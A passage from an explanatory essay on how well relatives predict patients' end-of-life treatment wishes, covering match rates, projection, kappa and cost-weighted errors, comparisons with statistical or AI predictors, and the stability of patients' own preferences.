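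| Decision | Match rate | Surrogate wrongly predicted yes | Surrogate wrongly predicted no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug, instead of no treatment | 96% | 4 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Procedure to remove the clot, instead of the drug | 87% | 9 pairs | 17 pairs |
| Standard randomised trial, instead of the drug | 74% | 18 pairs | 34 pairs |
| Adaptive trial, whose design changes as results come in | 49% | 43 pairs | 59 pairs |

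The 96% looks impressive, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug. Of the five who would have refused it, surrogates identified one.

How someone wants to die can be harder to predict than which treatment they want. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over believed about their partner with the partner's own answers. Eighty-one percent knew whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely to regain capacity. But 42% were wrong about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner, even when the researchers counted "important" and "very important" as the same answer.

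Relatives can also know what someone values but misjudge how much it matters to her. In a study of 228 pairs that Clayton and colleagues describe, surrogates underestimated how important it was to patients not to be a burden, to choose who helped with their care, and to take part in social activities. If the mother had arranged her old age around not being a burden, her daughter might know this and still give it too little weight when predicting her mother's choices.

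### Which way surrogates err

Relatives seem more likely to predict that a patient wants life-sustaining treatment when she doesn't than to make the opposite mistake. A match rate can't reveal this tendency, because it also produces correct answers whenever patients do want treatment. Frey and colleagues therefore used signal detection analysis, which separately estimates how well a predictor distinguishes patients who want treatment from those who don't, and how readily the predictor answers "treat" when unsure. Both relatives who answered alone and families who discussed the question together leaned towards treatment.

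But this doesn't always hold. In the stroke study, surrogates wrongly predicted refusal more often than acceptance for the clot-removal procedure and for both trials. Clayton and colleagues also report a study of 64 pairs in which, among families who had done little planning, White surrogates tended to predict too much treatment and Black surrogates too little. Caution may lead relatives to favour familiar life support but lean against a new procedure or an experiment, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

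A more consistent finding is that surrogates project their own wishes onto the patient. In *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) asked surrogates what they would want for themselves and what the other person would want. In the first study, 60 college students predicted a parent's choices, and in the second, surrogates chosen by 361 elderly outpatients predicted those patients' choices. In both studies, the predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to those of the person they were predicting.

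In *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007) studied 2,750 couples and also found that both husbands and wives projected their own preferences onto their spouses, whether or not they had discussed the matter. Spouses were wrong 13% of the time about a scenario with cognitive impairment and 26% of the time about one with physical pain. A 2008 analysis of the same number of couples, which did not count "don't know" as a match, put the match rate at 62–77%.

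Projection can help a surrogate predict correctly. If the daughter would refuse a ventilator and predicts that her mother would too, she will usually be right if they have similar views, as relatives often do. Fagerlin and colleagues found that most errors came from projecting wrongly, but also that surrogates who projected were right more often than those who predicted the opposite of their own wishes. Telling the daughter to ignore what she would want could therefore make her less accurate, unless she had a better basis for her prediction.

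Relatives who project their own preferences can still care what the patient wants. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not put their own entirely aside. The study suggests that some mismatches arise because partners differ in how much risk they will accept. Two people could agree that life without awareness isn't worth living, but one might take a 30% chance of recovery that the other would refuse.

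### Attempts to make surrogates more accurate

Letting patients choose their surrogate doesn't seem to improve accuracy. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit in their 2006 review. In the Swiss families, the relative the person had chosen matched 68% of answers, against 70% for the relative the law would appoint. These were the same relative in 41% of cases. Some relationships may help a little. Clayton and colleagues cite studies in which wives predicted better than husbands, and spouses better than adult children, but Meier and colleagues found no reliable difference between men and women in how well they knew their partner's treatment preferences.

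The evidence on whether discussion helps is more mixed. In Sulmasy and colleagues' 300 pairs, the odds of a match were 1.89 times as high when the patient had talked in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care. For a surrogate who would otherwise match 67% of the patient's answers, that would mean matching about 79%. But Moorman and colleagues found no benefit among their couples, and the 2006 review found none either. Such comparisons are also hard to interpret, because families who talk about dying may know each other better to begin with.

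The randomised trial in *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) avoids that problem. It assigned 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates to five groups. Surrogates predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine illnesses. Those in the control group predicted without help. In the other four groups, the surrogate first read a directive that the patient had completed. In two of these groups the directive recorded choices for particular scenarios, and in the other two it described the patient's values. In one group of each pair, the surrogate and patient also discussed the directive.

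None of the four kinds of help significantly improved surrogates' accuracy for any illness or treatment, even though some surrogates had just read the patient's choices, which might have given them some of the answers. These surrogates may have failed to apply what they read to new questions, or the patients may have answered inconsistently. Match rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Discussion did lead pairs to see the surrogate as better informed and more comfortable, at least when the patient had not written a directive before the trial.

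Later trials are somewhat more encouraging. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022) studied 58 pairs of patients and surrogates in a Portuguese palliative care service. A doctor spent 40 to 50 minutes with each pair, discussing the patient's directive with half of them and symptoms with the other half. A month later, agreement had risen on eight of the directive's 12 items in the first group and on three in the second. Agreement on refusing resuscitation, for example, rose from 72% to 83% in the first group and fell from 66% to 62% in the second. None of these changes was statistically significant, and with 29 pairs in each group the trial could have detected only a large effect.

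The best evidence that planning can help comes from *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (2024), a randomised trial with 426 pairs of patients and surrogates. Health workers at dialysis centres led the planning. Pairs in the planning group agreed on the goals of end-of-life care more often than pairs who received usual care. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ditto and colleagues, because agreeing on goals is different from predicting a choice about each treatment. Pairs like these may also have had more room to improve. In an earlier study of African American dialysis patients, cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative*, only 35% of surrogates agreed with the patient about goals.

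Discussion does seem to raise confidence fairly often. In Batteux and colleagues' study, people who had talked with their partner about the end of life felt they knew the partner's wishes better, and those who felt this were more confident that they had decided correctly. Yet they were no more likely to decide as they predicted their partner would. More than 80% of the Swiss respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well, but they scored only about half a question out of three higher on medical treatment than the less confident respondents. If the daughter told the doctors she was certain, that would be weak evidence that she was right.

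After the Swiss relatives had answered alone, Frey and colleagues asked each family to discuss the same questions and agree on answers. Some families talked for as long as an hour and a half. The researchers also calculated the majority vote among the separate answers. Discussion matched 71% of the person's answers and voting matched 72%, while a relative picked at random matched 67%. These differences were too small to show that any method was better than the others.

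Groups may still have an advantage on hard questions. Where the people playing the patient had no clear majority view, only discussion and voting did better than chance at distinguishing those who wanted treatment from those who didn't. However, the vote's result depended on how ties among the relatives were counted, and these occurred 17% of the time. Frey and colleagues counted every tie as a refusal because they expected relatives to lean towards treatment. If they had counted ties as acceptance, the vote would have matched only 64% of answers.

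Besides accuracy, people's own preferences are a reason to let them choose their surrogate or to involve the whole family. Frey and colleagues asked another 668 people how they would want such a decision made. They ranked a surrogate chosen by the patient first, the two family methods next, and a statistical rule based on what similar patients want last.

### Whether a mismatch is a mistake

Broström and Johansson (2009), in *Surrogates have not been shown to make inaccurate substituted judgments*, reject the usual conclusion that low match rates show surrogates to be bad at substituted judgment. They don't dispute the rates, but they argue that the standard concerns the patient's considered decision, not what she tells a researcher.

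Broström also suggests that researchers missed this because they assumed no evidence of what a patient would have preferred could be better than a preference she actually held at some point. But a mother who ticked "no" on a form after two minutes' thought might have answered differently after a long talk with a stroke doctor, and her daughter might have known that she would.

Surrogates could be much better at substituted judgment than their match rates suggest, but we would need evidence to think this likely. Suppose surrogates fail to match 32% of reported answers but would correctly predict about 90% of considered decisions. Then on at least 22% of all questions, the person's considered decision would have to differ from her reported answer, and the surrogate would have to have predicted the considered decision.

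The evidence on projection also counts against their argument. If relatives were predicting what the patient would want on reflection, rather than her hasty answers, there would be no obvious reason for their predictions to resemble their own wishes so closely. Careful thought could explain the resemblance if it brought patients round to their relatives' views, but it would have to do so both for patients whose relatives would want treatment themselves and for patients whose relatives would refuse it.

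Broström and Johansson underestimate what researchers can do when they also claim that no study of this kind could ever show surrogates to be inaccurate. Researchers can explain each illness properly, show people a video of it, give them a week to think and question them in private. The answers would still concern an imagined illness, but people would give them in conditions close to the favourable ones Broström and Johansson describe. If surrogates still matched only two-thirds of those answers, it would be much harder to argue that they were good at substituted judgment.

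Anyone who uses this argument to defend relatives also gives up evidence in their favour. If mismatches with reported answers aren't evidence that surrogates are inaccurate, then matches aren't evidence that they are accurate, and the 68% match rate doesn't support relying on them. Someone could also use the same argument to excuse a computer model's poor match rate.

Johansson and Broström (2014), in *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment*, defend a different claim, that objections based on empirical research give no reason to abandon the standard. This is easier to accept, because if relatives often mispredict what patients want, hospitals could look for better predictors and still aim to give patients what they would have chosen. Johansson and Broström themselves write, in a 2016 article on enrolling incapacitated people in research, that studies indicate surrogates'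 predictions of people's preferences about taking part "are not very accurate".

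## What a match rate of two-thirds means

To judge how much relatives know about what patients want, we need to compare the 68% match rate from the 2006 review with the rate someone could achieve without knowing the patient at all.

### One hundred patients and their surrogates

Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether they would want a ventilator after a severe stroke, and ask each person's surrogate to predict the answer. The numbers below are invented but give the same match rate as the review.

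| | Person would refuse | Person would want treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts refusal | 49 | 11 | 60 |
| Surrogate predicts treatment | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The surrogates match 49 refusals and 19 acceptances, or 68 answers out of 100. A stranger who predicted "refuse" every time would match 70.

Some of the surrogates' matches would have happened by luck. If they had assigned their 60 refusals and 40 acceptances at random, surrogate and patient would both have said "refuse" in 42% of cases (70% × 60%) and "treat" in 12% (30% × 40%). The total, 54%, is the chance agreement, the match rate we would expect if the predictions were unrelated to the individual patients.

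Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance agreement and a perfect score a predictor closes:

kappa = (match rate − chance agreement) ÷ (100% − chance agreement) = (68 − 54) ÷ (100 − 54) ≈ 0.30

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The stranger, who always says "refuse", has a kappa of 0 because their 70% match rate equals the agreement expected by chance.

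Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for people who would refuse treatment and one for people who would want it. The surrogates are right about 49 of the 70 who would refuse (70%) and 19 of the 30 who would want treatment (63%), so their balanced accuracy is about 67%. The stranger is right about everyone who would refuse and nobody who would want treatment, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

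So the stranger has the better match rate, while the surrogates do better on kappa and balanced accuracy. If all mistakes were equally bad and a hospital wanted to give as many of these 100 people as possible what they said they wanted, it should follow the stranger. But only the surrogates can tell these patients apart.

### When almost everyone gives the same answer

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2013 study of four stroke decisions, shows how far these measures can differ in real data. The kappas below are from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from its counts for the 200 pairs.

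| Decision | Surrogates' match rate | Match rate of the most common answer | Kappa | Surrogates' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 59% |
| Procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 53% |
| Standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 55% |
| Adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | 49% |

Predicting the most common answer for every patient matched more patients than the surrogates did on all four decisions. This method has some advantage here, because the most common answer comes from the same patients it is used to predict. Anyone could have guessed that most people would want the drug, but it was much less obvious that a majority would join the adaptive trial after most had refused the standard one. Someone who guessed "refuse" for both trials would have matched only 42% of patients on the adaptive one.

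Statisticians call a high match rate with a low kappa, such as the 96% and 0.18 here, the kappa paradox. When 195 of 200 patients want a drug and 195 surrogates predict that they do, chance agreement is already about 95%, so the surrogates can hardly improve on it. The researchers thought kappa understated the agreement, so they also reported AC1, which counts little agreement as chance when almost everyone gives the same answer. AC1 was 0.96 for the drug.

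AC1 may fairly summarize how often the pairs agreed, but it can't show that the surrogates knew their patients, because a stranger who predicted "yes" for all 200 would have scored 0.97. Kappa is more informative about that, but for the drug it depends on only five patients who would have refused, so one more correct prediction would have changed it a lot.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

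A match rate gives every mistake the same weight. But if the doctors wrongly remove the mother's ventilator, she dies, whereas if they wrongly keep her on it, they can still remove it later.

Suppose withholding treatment someone wanted does three units of harm, and giving treatment someone would have refused does one. In the invented example, the surrogates make 11 mistakes of the first kind and 21 of the second, for a total of 33 + 21 = 54 units. Always refusing treatment would do 90 units of harm, because all 30 people who wanted treatment would go without it. Always treating would do 70.

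| | Surrogates | Always "refuse" | Always "treat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 68% | 70% | 30% |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost if mistakes are equally bad | 32 | 30 | 70 |
| Cost if wrongly withholding is 3 times as bad | 54 | 90 | 70 |
| Cost if wrongly withholding is 10 times as bad | 131 | 300 | 70 |

The best predictor therefore depends on the measure. The surrogates are the least harmful predictor if wrongly withholding treatment is between about 1.1 and 4.5 times as bad as wrongly giving it. Above that range, treating everyone is least harmful, even though it would match only 30% of the answers.

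Doctors already treat some mistakes in predicting recovery as worse than others. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* covers patients with prolonged seizures. Its expert panel, which included a patient representative, thought most patients would find it far worse to die because of a wrongly pessimistic forecast than to face a long period of uncertainty. The panel therefore required strong evidence before recommending that doctors use a predictor of poor outcome when advising families.

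The panel also recognised that patients' values vary greatly. If the mother dreads dependence more than an early death, wrongly keeping her alive may be the worse mistake for her. Somebody therefore also has to predict how she would weigh the two mistakes against each other.

*Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) makes the more general criticism that measuring predictive accuracy addresses treatment decisions only indirectly. The paper instead judges a treatment rule by its maximum regret, which is the most its results could fall short of those from the best possible choice. For surrogates, this would mean comparing the harm from acting on each predictor's answers, as the cost rows above do in a simple way.

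### Why a probability is more useful than a yes or no

A surrogate's prediction can be useful even when it is probably wrong. In the example, 70% of all patients would refuse treatment, compared with 82% (49 of 60) of those whose surrogates predict refusal and 52.5% (21 of 40) of those whose surrogates predict treatment. A prediction of treatment is therefore wrong slightly more often than it is right, but it still identifies patients who are much more likely than average to want treatment (47.5% versus 30%).

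Whether the doctors should act on this depends on how bad each mistake would be. If p is the chance that the mother would refuse the ventilator, and wrongly stopping treatment is still three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, then the expected harm is p from continuing and 3 × (1 − p) from stopping. The two are equal when p is 75%, so the doctors should stop only if p is higher. They should stop at 82% and continue at 52.5%. They should also continue at 70%, the figure for someone they know nothing about, even though she would probably refuse.

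If a predictor outputs only "refuse", doctors can't tell whether it assigned refusal a probability of 51% or 99%, and they need to know. With the probability, they could set a higher threshold for withholding treatment from a patient who feared dying too early and a lower one for a patient who feared dependence.

This only works if the predictor is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the people to whom it gives an 80% chance of refusal do refuse. A good predictor also has to give different probabilities to people who would answer differently. A model that gave all 100 people in the example a 70% chance of refusal would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help tell them apart.

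The surrogates in the stroke study rated their certainty about each prediction from 0 (completely unsure) to 10 (completely sure). Their average certainty was 8.4 for the drug, 8.0 for the clot-removal procedure, 7.8 for the standard trial and 7.5 for the adaptive trial. The researchers concluded that people were "to some degree calibrated", because certainty was lowest where predictions were worst. The order does match, but certainty fell by less than one point while the match rate fell from 96% to 49%. The scale didn't measure probability, so a rating of 7.5 needn't mean a 75% chance of being right. Even so, a doctor who heard these ratings would have had little warning that the surrogates' predictions about the adaptive trial were no better than a coin toss.

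Rid and Wendler note that because a P3 gives a probability, it also estimates the chance that its prediction is wrong. They worry that this could add to a surrogate's burden. A daughter who feels sure she is carrying out her mother's wishes might find it hard to learn that three in ten similar women would have chosen differently. That is a good reason for doctors to present the number carefully, but giving her only a yes or no would not make the prediction more accurate.

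### Predictors that know nothing about the individual

*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) compared surrogates' predictions with a method that used no information about the individual patient and always predicted the most common answer to each question. The study included 401 outpatients, with a mean age of 73, and the surrogates they had chosen. These appear to be the same pairs as in Ditto and colleagues' randomised trial.

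Clayton and colleagues report that surrogates had an average match rate of 74–75%. This is above the 68% in the review, but no better than always predicting the most common answer.

In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time* (2002), Houts, Smucker and colleagues followed healthy outpatients and their surrogates for two years and questioned them three times. They built a model from the patients' first answers and updated it at the end. Both versions predicted patients' preferences more accurately than surrogates predicting at the same time. When the researchers added facts such as age, gender and whether the patient had made plans for future care, the model was still more accurate than the surrogates.

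The original model covered 27 items on which patients' answers met a threshold for inclusion. Two years later, four of these items no longer met the threshold and five others did. Every change in the most common preferences was towards refusing treatment. Houts and colleagues concluded that such models need regular updating. The threshold also limits what the comparison shows, because it may have excluded questions on which patients were evenly split. The most common answer would do worst on those questions, and knowing the patient might help most.

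Both studies relied on the most common answers among outpatients in the research. Shalowitz and colleagues instead took a rule from earlier surveys of the American public and tested it on other researchers' patients. They called it a population-based treatment indicator, and it works as follows:

1. If there is at least a 1% chance that treatment will leave the patient able to reason, remember and communicate, predict that she wants it.
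2. If there is more than a 99% chance that she will permanently lack these abilities, predict that she would refuse.

One of the surveys behind the rule found that 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Shalowitz and colleagues then went back to the studies in their 2006 review and selected the scenarios that described a life-saving treatment and its likely result. They included only those for which the original researchers had published both the surrogates' accuracy and the share of patients who wanted treatment. Rid and Wendler report that there were 47. The indicator matched 78.5% of the patients' answers and the surrogates matched 78.4%.

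Both figures are about ten points above the review's average. Shalowitz and colleagues suspected that the selected scenarios were easier, because many concerned the patient's current health or familiar conditions and treatments such as coma and resuscitation. Both predictors were tested on the same questions, so their figures can be compared fairly, but the indicator's 78.5% shouldn't be compared with the surrogates' 68% average across the review.

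The rule Shalowitz and colleagues tested was also looser than the one they stated. Many scenarios gave no percentages and said, for example, that recovery from a coma was "unlikely". An unlikely recovery could easily have a 5% chance, in which case the 1% rule would predict treatment. But they counted any negative description as a prediction of refusal and any positive one as a prediction of treatment. The test therefore supports something like "people want treatment when the outlook sounds good" more than it supports a 1% threshold.

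Matching the surrogates' score with so little information is still striking. Rid and Wendler connect it with research in many fields comparing expert judgement with statistical prediction. The statistical method was about as accurate as the experts 40% of the time and more accurate the other 60%. They expect a model that uses patients' individual characteristics to be more accurate than both the average answer and surrogates. Nobody had built such a P3 when they wrote, and later tests of machine-learning predictors need to be considered separately.

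Surrogates and the indicator can have equal match rates without getting the same patients right. In the invented example, the surrogates and the stranger disagree about 40 people, and the surrogates are right about 19 of them. If withholding wanted treatment is as bad as giving unwanted treatment, a hospital would do best to ignore the surrogates, because even when they predict that a patient would want treatment, the patient would refuse it slightly more often than not. If withholding wanted treatment is three times as bad, the hospital would do best to follow them. A hospital can't work this out from a study that reports only the two match rates.

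### Counting "uncertain" as "treat"

Match rates also depend on how researchers count surrogates who say they don't know. Johansson and Broström (2008), in *Turning failures into successes*, found that a significant number of studies counted an uncertain answer as a prediction that the patient would want treatment, on the grounds that doctors normally treat unless someone refuses. Johansson and Broström argue that this is confused. If the daughter says she has no idea what her mother would want, the doctors may well continue the ventilator, but she hasn't predicted that her mother would choose it.

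The effect can be large. Suppose that 20 of the 40 surrogates who appeared to predict treatment in the example had actually said they were unsure, and that eight of their patients would want treatment and 12 would refuse. The surrogates then made 80 real predictions, of which 60 were right. The same answers now give three different match rates:

| How researchers count the 20 unsure surrogates | Match rate |
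|---|---|
| As predictions of treatment | 68% |
| As failures to match | 60% |
| Not at all | 75% |

Counting the surrogates' 20 unsure answers as predictions of treatment makes eight of them correct and turns the other 12 into predictions of unwanted treatment. Those 12 are more than half of the surrogates' 21 apparent mistakes in that direction. Some of the evidence that relatives lean towards treatment could therefore reflect how researchers recorded doubt, at least in studies that used this method.

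The coding would make sense for estimating how often patients would get the treatment they wanted under current practice, because patients are often treated when their surrogate is unsure. But that estimate would measure the whole decision process, including the hospital's default, and not just the surrogate's knowledge.

It is better to report uncertainty separately from errors. Clayton and colleagues describe a 2008 analysis of 2,750 couples in which spouses were wrong in 12–22% of cases and uncertain in another 11–16%, depending on the scenario. Spouses were less often uncertain when patients had discussed their preferences with someone, but no kind of planning reduced the odds of an error. Coding uncertain answers as choices for treatment could have made this difference in uncertainty look like an improvement or a decline in accuracy, depending on what the patients wanted.

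The stroke study had no "undecided" option, and its researchers acknowledged that this forced some people into choices they were uncomfortable with or didn't fully understand. If many surrogates were guessing about the adaptive trial, we would expect a match rate near 50%.

### Whether surrogates do better than chance

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) states that surrogates are "no more reliable than chance" at predicting patients' preferences, and suggests that AI may be more reliable overall. If surrogates were that unreliable, a P4 would only have to do better than chance to improve on them. The article gives no source for the claim where it appears. Elsewhere it cites research in which surrogates failed in a third to a half of cases. They were therefore right in half to two-thirds of cases, and only the low end of that range is no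 better than chance.

Other writers are more cautious. Rid and Wendler describe surrogates as "only somewhat better than chance", and Howard and colleagues report that surrogates are right 54–68% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that people in a single 1994 study predicted their partner's choices at chance level, but it also gives the much higher average from the 2006 review.

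Prince and colleagues' statement is generally false if chance means a coin toss. The review's 68% came from 19,526 pairs of answers, too many for luck to explain an 18-point advantage over a coin. The statement is more plausible if chance means the agreement expected from how often each side says yes. In the stroke study, a standard significance test couldn't rule out luck for any of the four decisions, including the one with a 96% match rate. When the Swiss relatives in Frey and colleagues' study answered alone, they also did no better than chance at telling patients apart on the questions that split people most evenly.

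The evidence better supports the claim that surrogates' match rates are no higher than those of someone who knows only what most people want. Even if that's true, surrogates may still know something about the patient. In the invented example, they match less often than the stranger but can still tell patients apart. Similarly, a 75% match rate wouldn't have shown that a P4's predictions reflected anything specific to the mother if 75% of people had given the same answer to each question in the test.

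## How stable a person's own answers are

Every match rate so far treats the person's own answer as fixed. But if the mother had said in a matching study in March that she would refuse a ventilator, she might have said the opposite in April. Her daughter's unchanged prediction would then have gone from right to wrong.

Researchers measure the stability of a person's answers with retest agreement, the share of questions the person answers the same way when asked again later. If the mother answered 24 questions twice and gave the same answer to 18 of them, her retest agreement would be 75%. Low retest agreement limits how well any predictor can score and makes it less clear what her first answers revealed about her.

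### Three reasons an answer changes

A person's answers may differ because she reported one carelessly. The mother might know what she wants but misread a question or tick the wrong box. She may also have changed her mind, perhaps because her friend in the nursing home died. Or she may have had no preference and made one up each time a researcher asked.

If researchers asked the mother the same question six times, her answers might look like this:

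| Reason for the change | Answers at six interviews |
|---|---|
| Careless slip | refuse, refuse, treat, refuse, refuse, refuse |
| Change of mind | refuse, refuse, refuse, treat, treat, treat |
| No settled preference | refuse, treat, treat, refuse, treat, refuse |

With only two interviews, any of these could appear as "refuse" followed by "treat". Six interviews make it easier to tell them apart, though someone with no settled preference could produce any of the three patterns by chance.

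The reason the mother's answers differ determines which one a predictor should match. It should match her usual answer if she slipped once, or her latest answer if she changed her mind. If she was making up her answers, none of them reflects a preference she already had.

### Two reviews with opposite conclusions

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with enough data to work out how often people's wishes stayed the same. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion after reviewing 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

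The two reviews covered different people, but that alone can't explain why their findings disagree. Murali and colleagues included only seriously ill patients, whose health, emotions and understanding of their illness can change quickly. Auriemma and colleagues also included older adults without serious illness, and found that their preferences were generally less stable than those of seriously ill patients. Leaving out the healthier people should therefore have made preferences look more stable in the review by Murali and colleagues.

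How the reviewers counted changes explains more of the difference. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable if she changed at least once during a study, and when a study gave several figures for instability, they used the highest. Auriemma and colleagues used either the share of people who were stable or the share of preferences that were, depending on what each study reported. A patient who answers ten questions twice and changes one answer has kept 90% of her preferences, but Murali and colleagues would class her as unstable.

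Asking more often also gives people more chances to change. Suppose that at every new interview, each patient has a 15% chance of giving a different answer from last time. The share who have changed at least once would be:

| Number of interviews | Patients who have changed at least once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 7 | 62% |

These patients are equally steady throughout, but most of them would count as stable in a study with two interviews and unstable in one with seven. Murali and colleagues reviewed studies that questioned patients two to seven times. Among the 15 good-quality studies, the share of patients who changed their answers was about seven percentage points higher for each additional assessment. In the invented example, the share rises by an average of about nine points per additional interview, so having more chances to record a change could by itself produce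 a similar pattern.

Murali and colleagues found a link between instability and the number of interviews, but no clear link with the length of follow-up. If patients mostly changed their minds for good as their illness progressed, we would expect longer studies to find more change. The results fit better with patients going back and forth between answers. This evidence is weak because the 15 studies asked different patients different questions, and Murali and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

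Some studies have found considerable stability over long periods. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, by Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, used a national survey that asked older Americans about life-prolonging treatment in 2012 and 2018. Physician's Weekly reports that 86% of 628 people gave the same answer both times about a scenario with severe disability, and 76% of 606 people gave the same answer about a scenario with severe pain. In a Spanish study, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, 86% of patients did not change their preferences.

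As with match rates, however, some of this agreement could come from chance. If each person had an 80% chance of refusing a treatment at each interview, regardless of their other answer, their two answers would still agree 68% of the time. Retest agreement of 70% on such a question would therefore be almost no evidence that people had lasting preferences.

Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals are generally more stable than requests for treatment. In the American survey, too, people who refused in 2012 were more consistent than the whole group, with 92% giving the same answer about disability and 86% about pain. People may hold refusals more firmly, but the same arithmetic could also produce this difference. In the random example, 80% of refusals would recur and only 20% of acceptances would, because refusal was more common.

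### Ratings, rankings and reasons

The same people's answers can look stable or unstable depending on the question. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, studied frail older people in south London who had recently been acutely ill. The 82 who answered the first questionnaire had a median age of 84. The researchers asked participants three times over six months to rate the importance of six aims from 0 to 4 and to say which mattered most.

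Etkind and colleagues counted a rating as stable if it never changed by more than one point. Ratings for extending life were stable in 61% of people, compared with 80–86% for each of the other aims, such as staying comfortable or independent. Similar numbers of people came to care more and less about extending life, so individual ratings changed a good deal without a strong trend across the group.

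People also disagreed most about extending life. Their ratings of it clustered at both ends of the scale, whereas most people consistently rated the other five aims as important. This may partly explain why ratings of those five looked steadier. Extending life is the aim closest to the mother's decision about the ventilator, so its divided and less steady ratings make that decision harder to predict.

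When participants had to name their single most important aim, 82% changed it at least once. Most of them thought several aims were important, so they may have been choosing between near-ties. Frail people's wishes look very unstable from the rankings alone but mostly stable from the ratings alone.

Participants were also poor at predicting whether their own preferences would change. Some expected to keep the same preferences but later changed their questionnaire answers, and others expected to change but didn't. Even if the mother had told her daughter that she would never change her mind about ventilators, she might still have changed it.

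People's reasons may be more stable than their choices. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different?*, gave 52 Swedish adults 37 cards describing things that might matter at the end of life, such as being free of pain. Each person ranked the ten most important, then did so again 5.5 to 12 months later. For the median participant, 60% of the top ten were the same, compared with about 27% if the cards had been picked at random.

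Participants could also write their own cards. One person's top priority changed from "To have my teddy bear with me" at the first interview to "To be entitled to euthanasia" at the second. After closely analysing 12 people's interviews, Eneslätt and colleagues concluded that the values and reasoning behind the choices seemed more stable than the rankings. For example, someone could care just as much about dignity in both interviews but pick a different card to express it. The comparison isn't exact, because judging whether two explanations express the same value takes more interpretation than counting cards.

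### What goes with a changed answer

Murali and colleagues identified changes in health, emotional state and understanding of prognosis as the main influences on patients' wishes. Cancer patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, but in a study of heart failure, patients in poorer health were more likely to switch to preferring an institution. Patients who felt hopeless tended to move towards valuing quality of life over length. Heart failure patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment.

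Better information can change an answer too. *Older patients and intensive care* describes research by Hui and colleagues in which people often overestimated how well resuscitation works, and some changed their wishes after learning the realistic outcomes. Those who changed their wishes may have wanted the same things from treatment all along but misjudged whether it would provide them.

Age and sex don't seem to affect how stable a person's preferences are. Murali and colleagues found nine studies on age and eight on gender, and none linked either with change. The Spanish and Swedish studies also found no effect of either. In the Spanish study, more illness and the death of a relative were associated with changed preferences. So a P3 might use the mother's age and sex to help predict what she wants, but they would be of little use in predicting how long she will go on wanting it.

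The evidence on advance planning is less consistent. Auriemma and colleagues found that people who had planned their care were more stable, but Murali and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which planning between interviews had no clear effect. Perhaps people with settled views are more likely to plan.

A hospital stay can temporarily change how much treatment a person wants. Ditto and colleagues interviewed the 401 older outpatients in their trial of advance directives three times, a year apart, about their own treatment wishes. They also interviewed the 88 who spent more than 48 hours in hospital during the study, roughly two weeks after they went home. These patients wanted less treatment than before, but by the next annual interview, several months after the hospital stay, they wanted almost as much as they had originally. The temporary drop was larger for resuscitation and artificial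 feeding than for less invasive treatments.

These patients' answers seem to have depended on how they felt at the time. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because careless answers would not all shift towards refusal and then shift back. A lasting change of mind also seems less likely, because if the patients had learned in hospital that treatment was worse than they thought, we would expect them to keep wanting less of it, unless they forgot.

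The dip may also help explain why Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent relationship between changes in health and changes in preferences. A researcher who interviewed these people two weeks after their hospital stay would have found a clear change in their preferences, while one who interviewed them only once a year would have found almost none.

If the daughter could ask her mother only once, the timing would matter. The mother may have felt differently a week after her remark in the car, and the daughter has no later conversation to compare with that remark.

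### Misremembered wishes

Asking people whether they have changed their minds is unreliable, because they often remember their earlier wishes as the same as their current ones. Stefanie Sharman, Maryanne Garry and colleagues found this both in people asked about their own wishes and in those who might have to decide for them. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reports that the potential surrogates were even less sensitive to changes in a loved one's wishes than the people themselves, and had false memories in 86% of cases.

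The daughter could therefore be wrong about her mother's wishes even if they had once discussed them in detail. If the mother had later changed her mind and said so, the daughter might remember her as always having held the new view. That mistake would do no harm if the new view were still current, but it would hide that her mother had wavered. The researchers recommended that living wills expire, so that people would have to review them.

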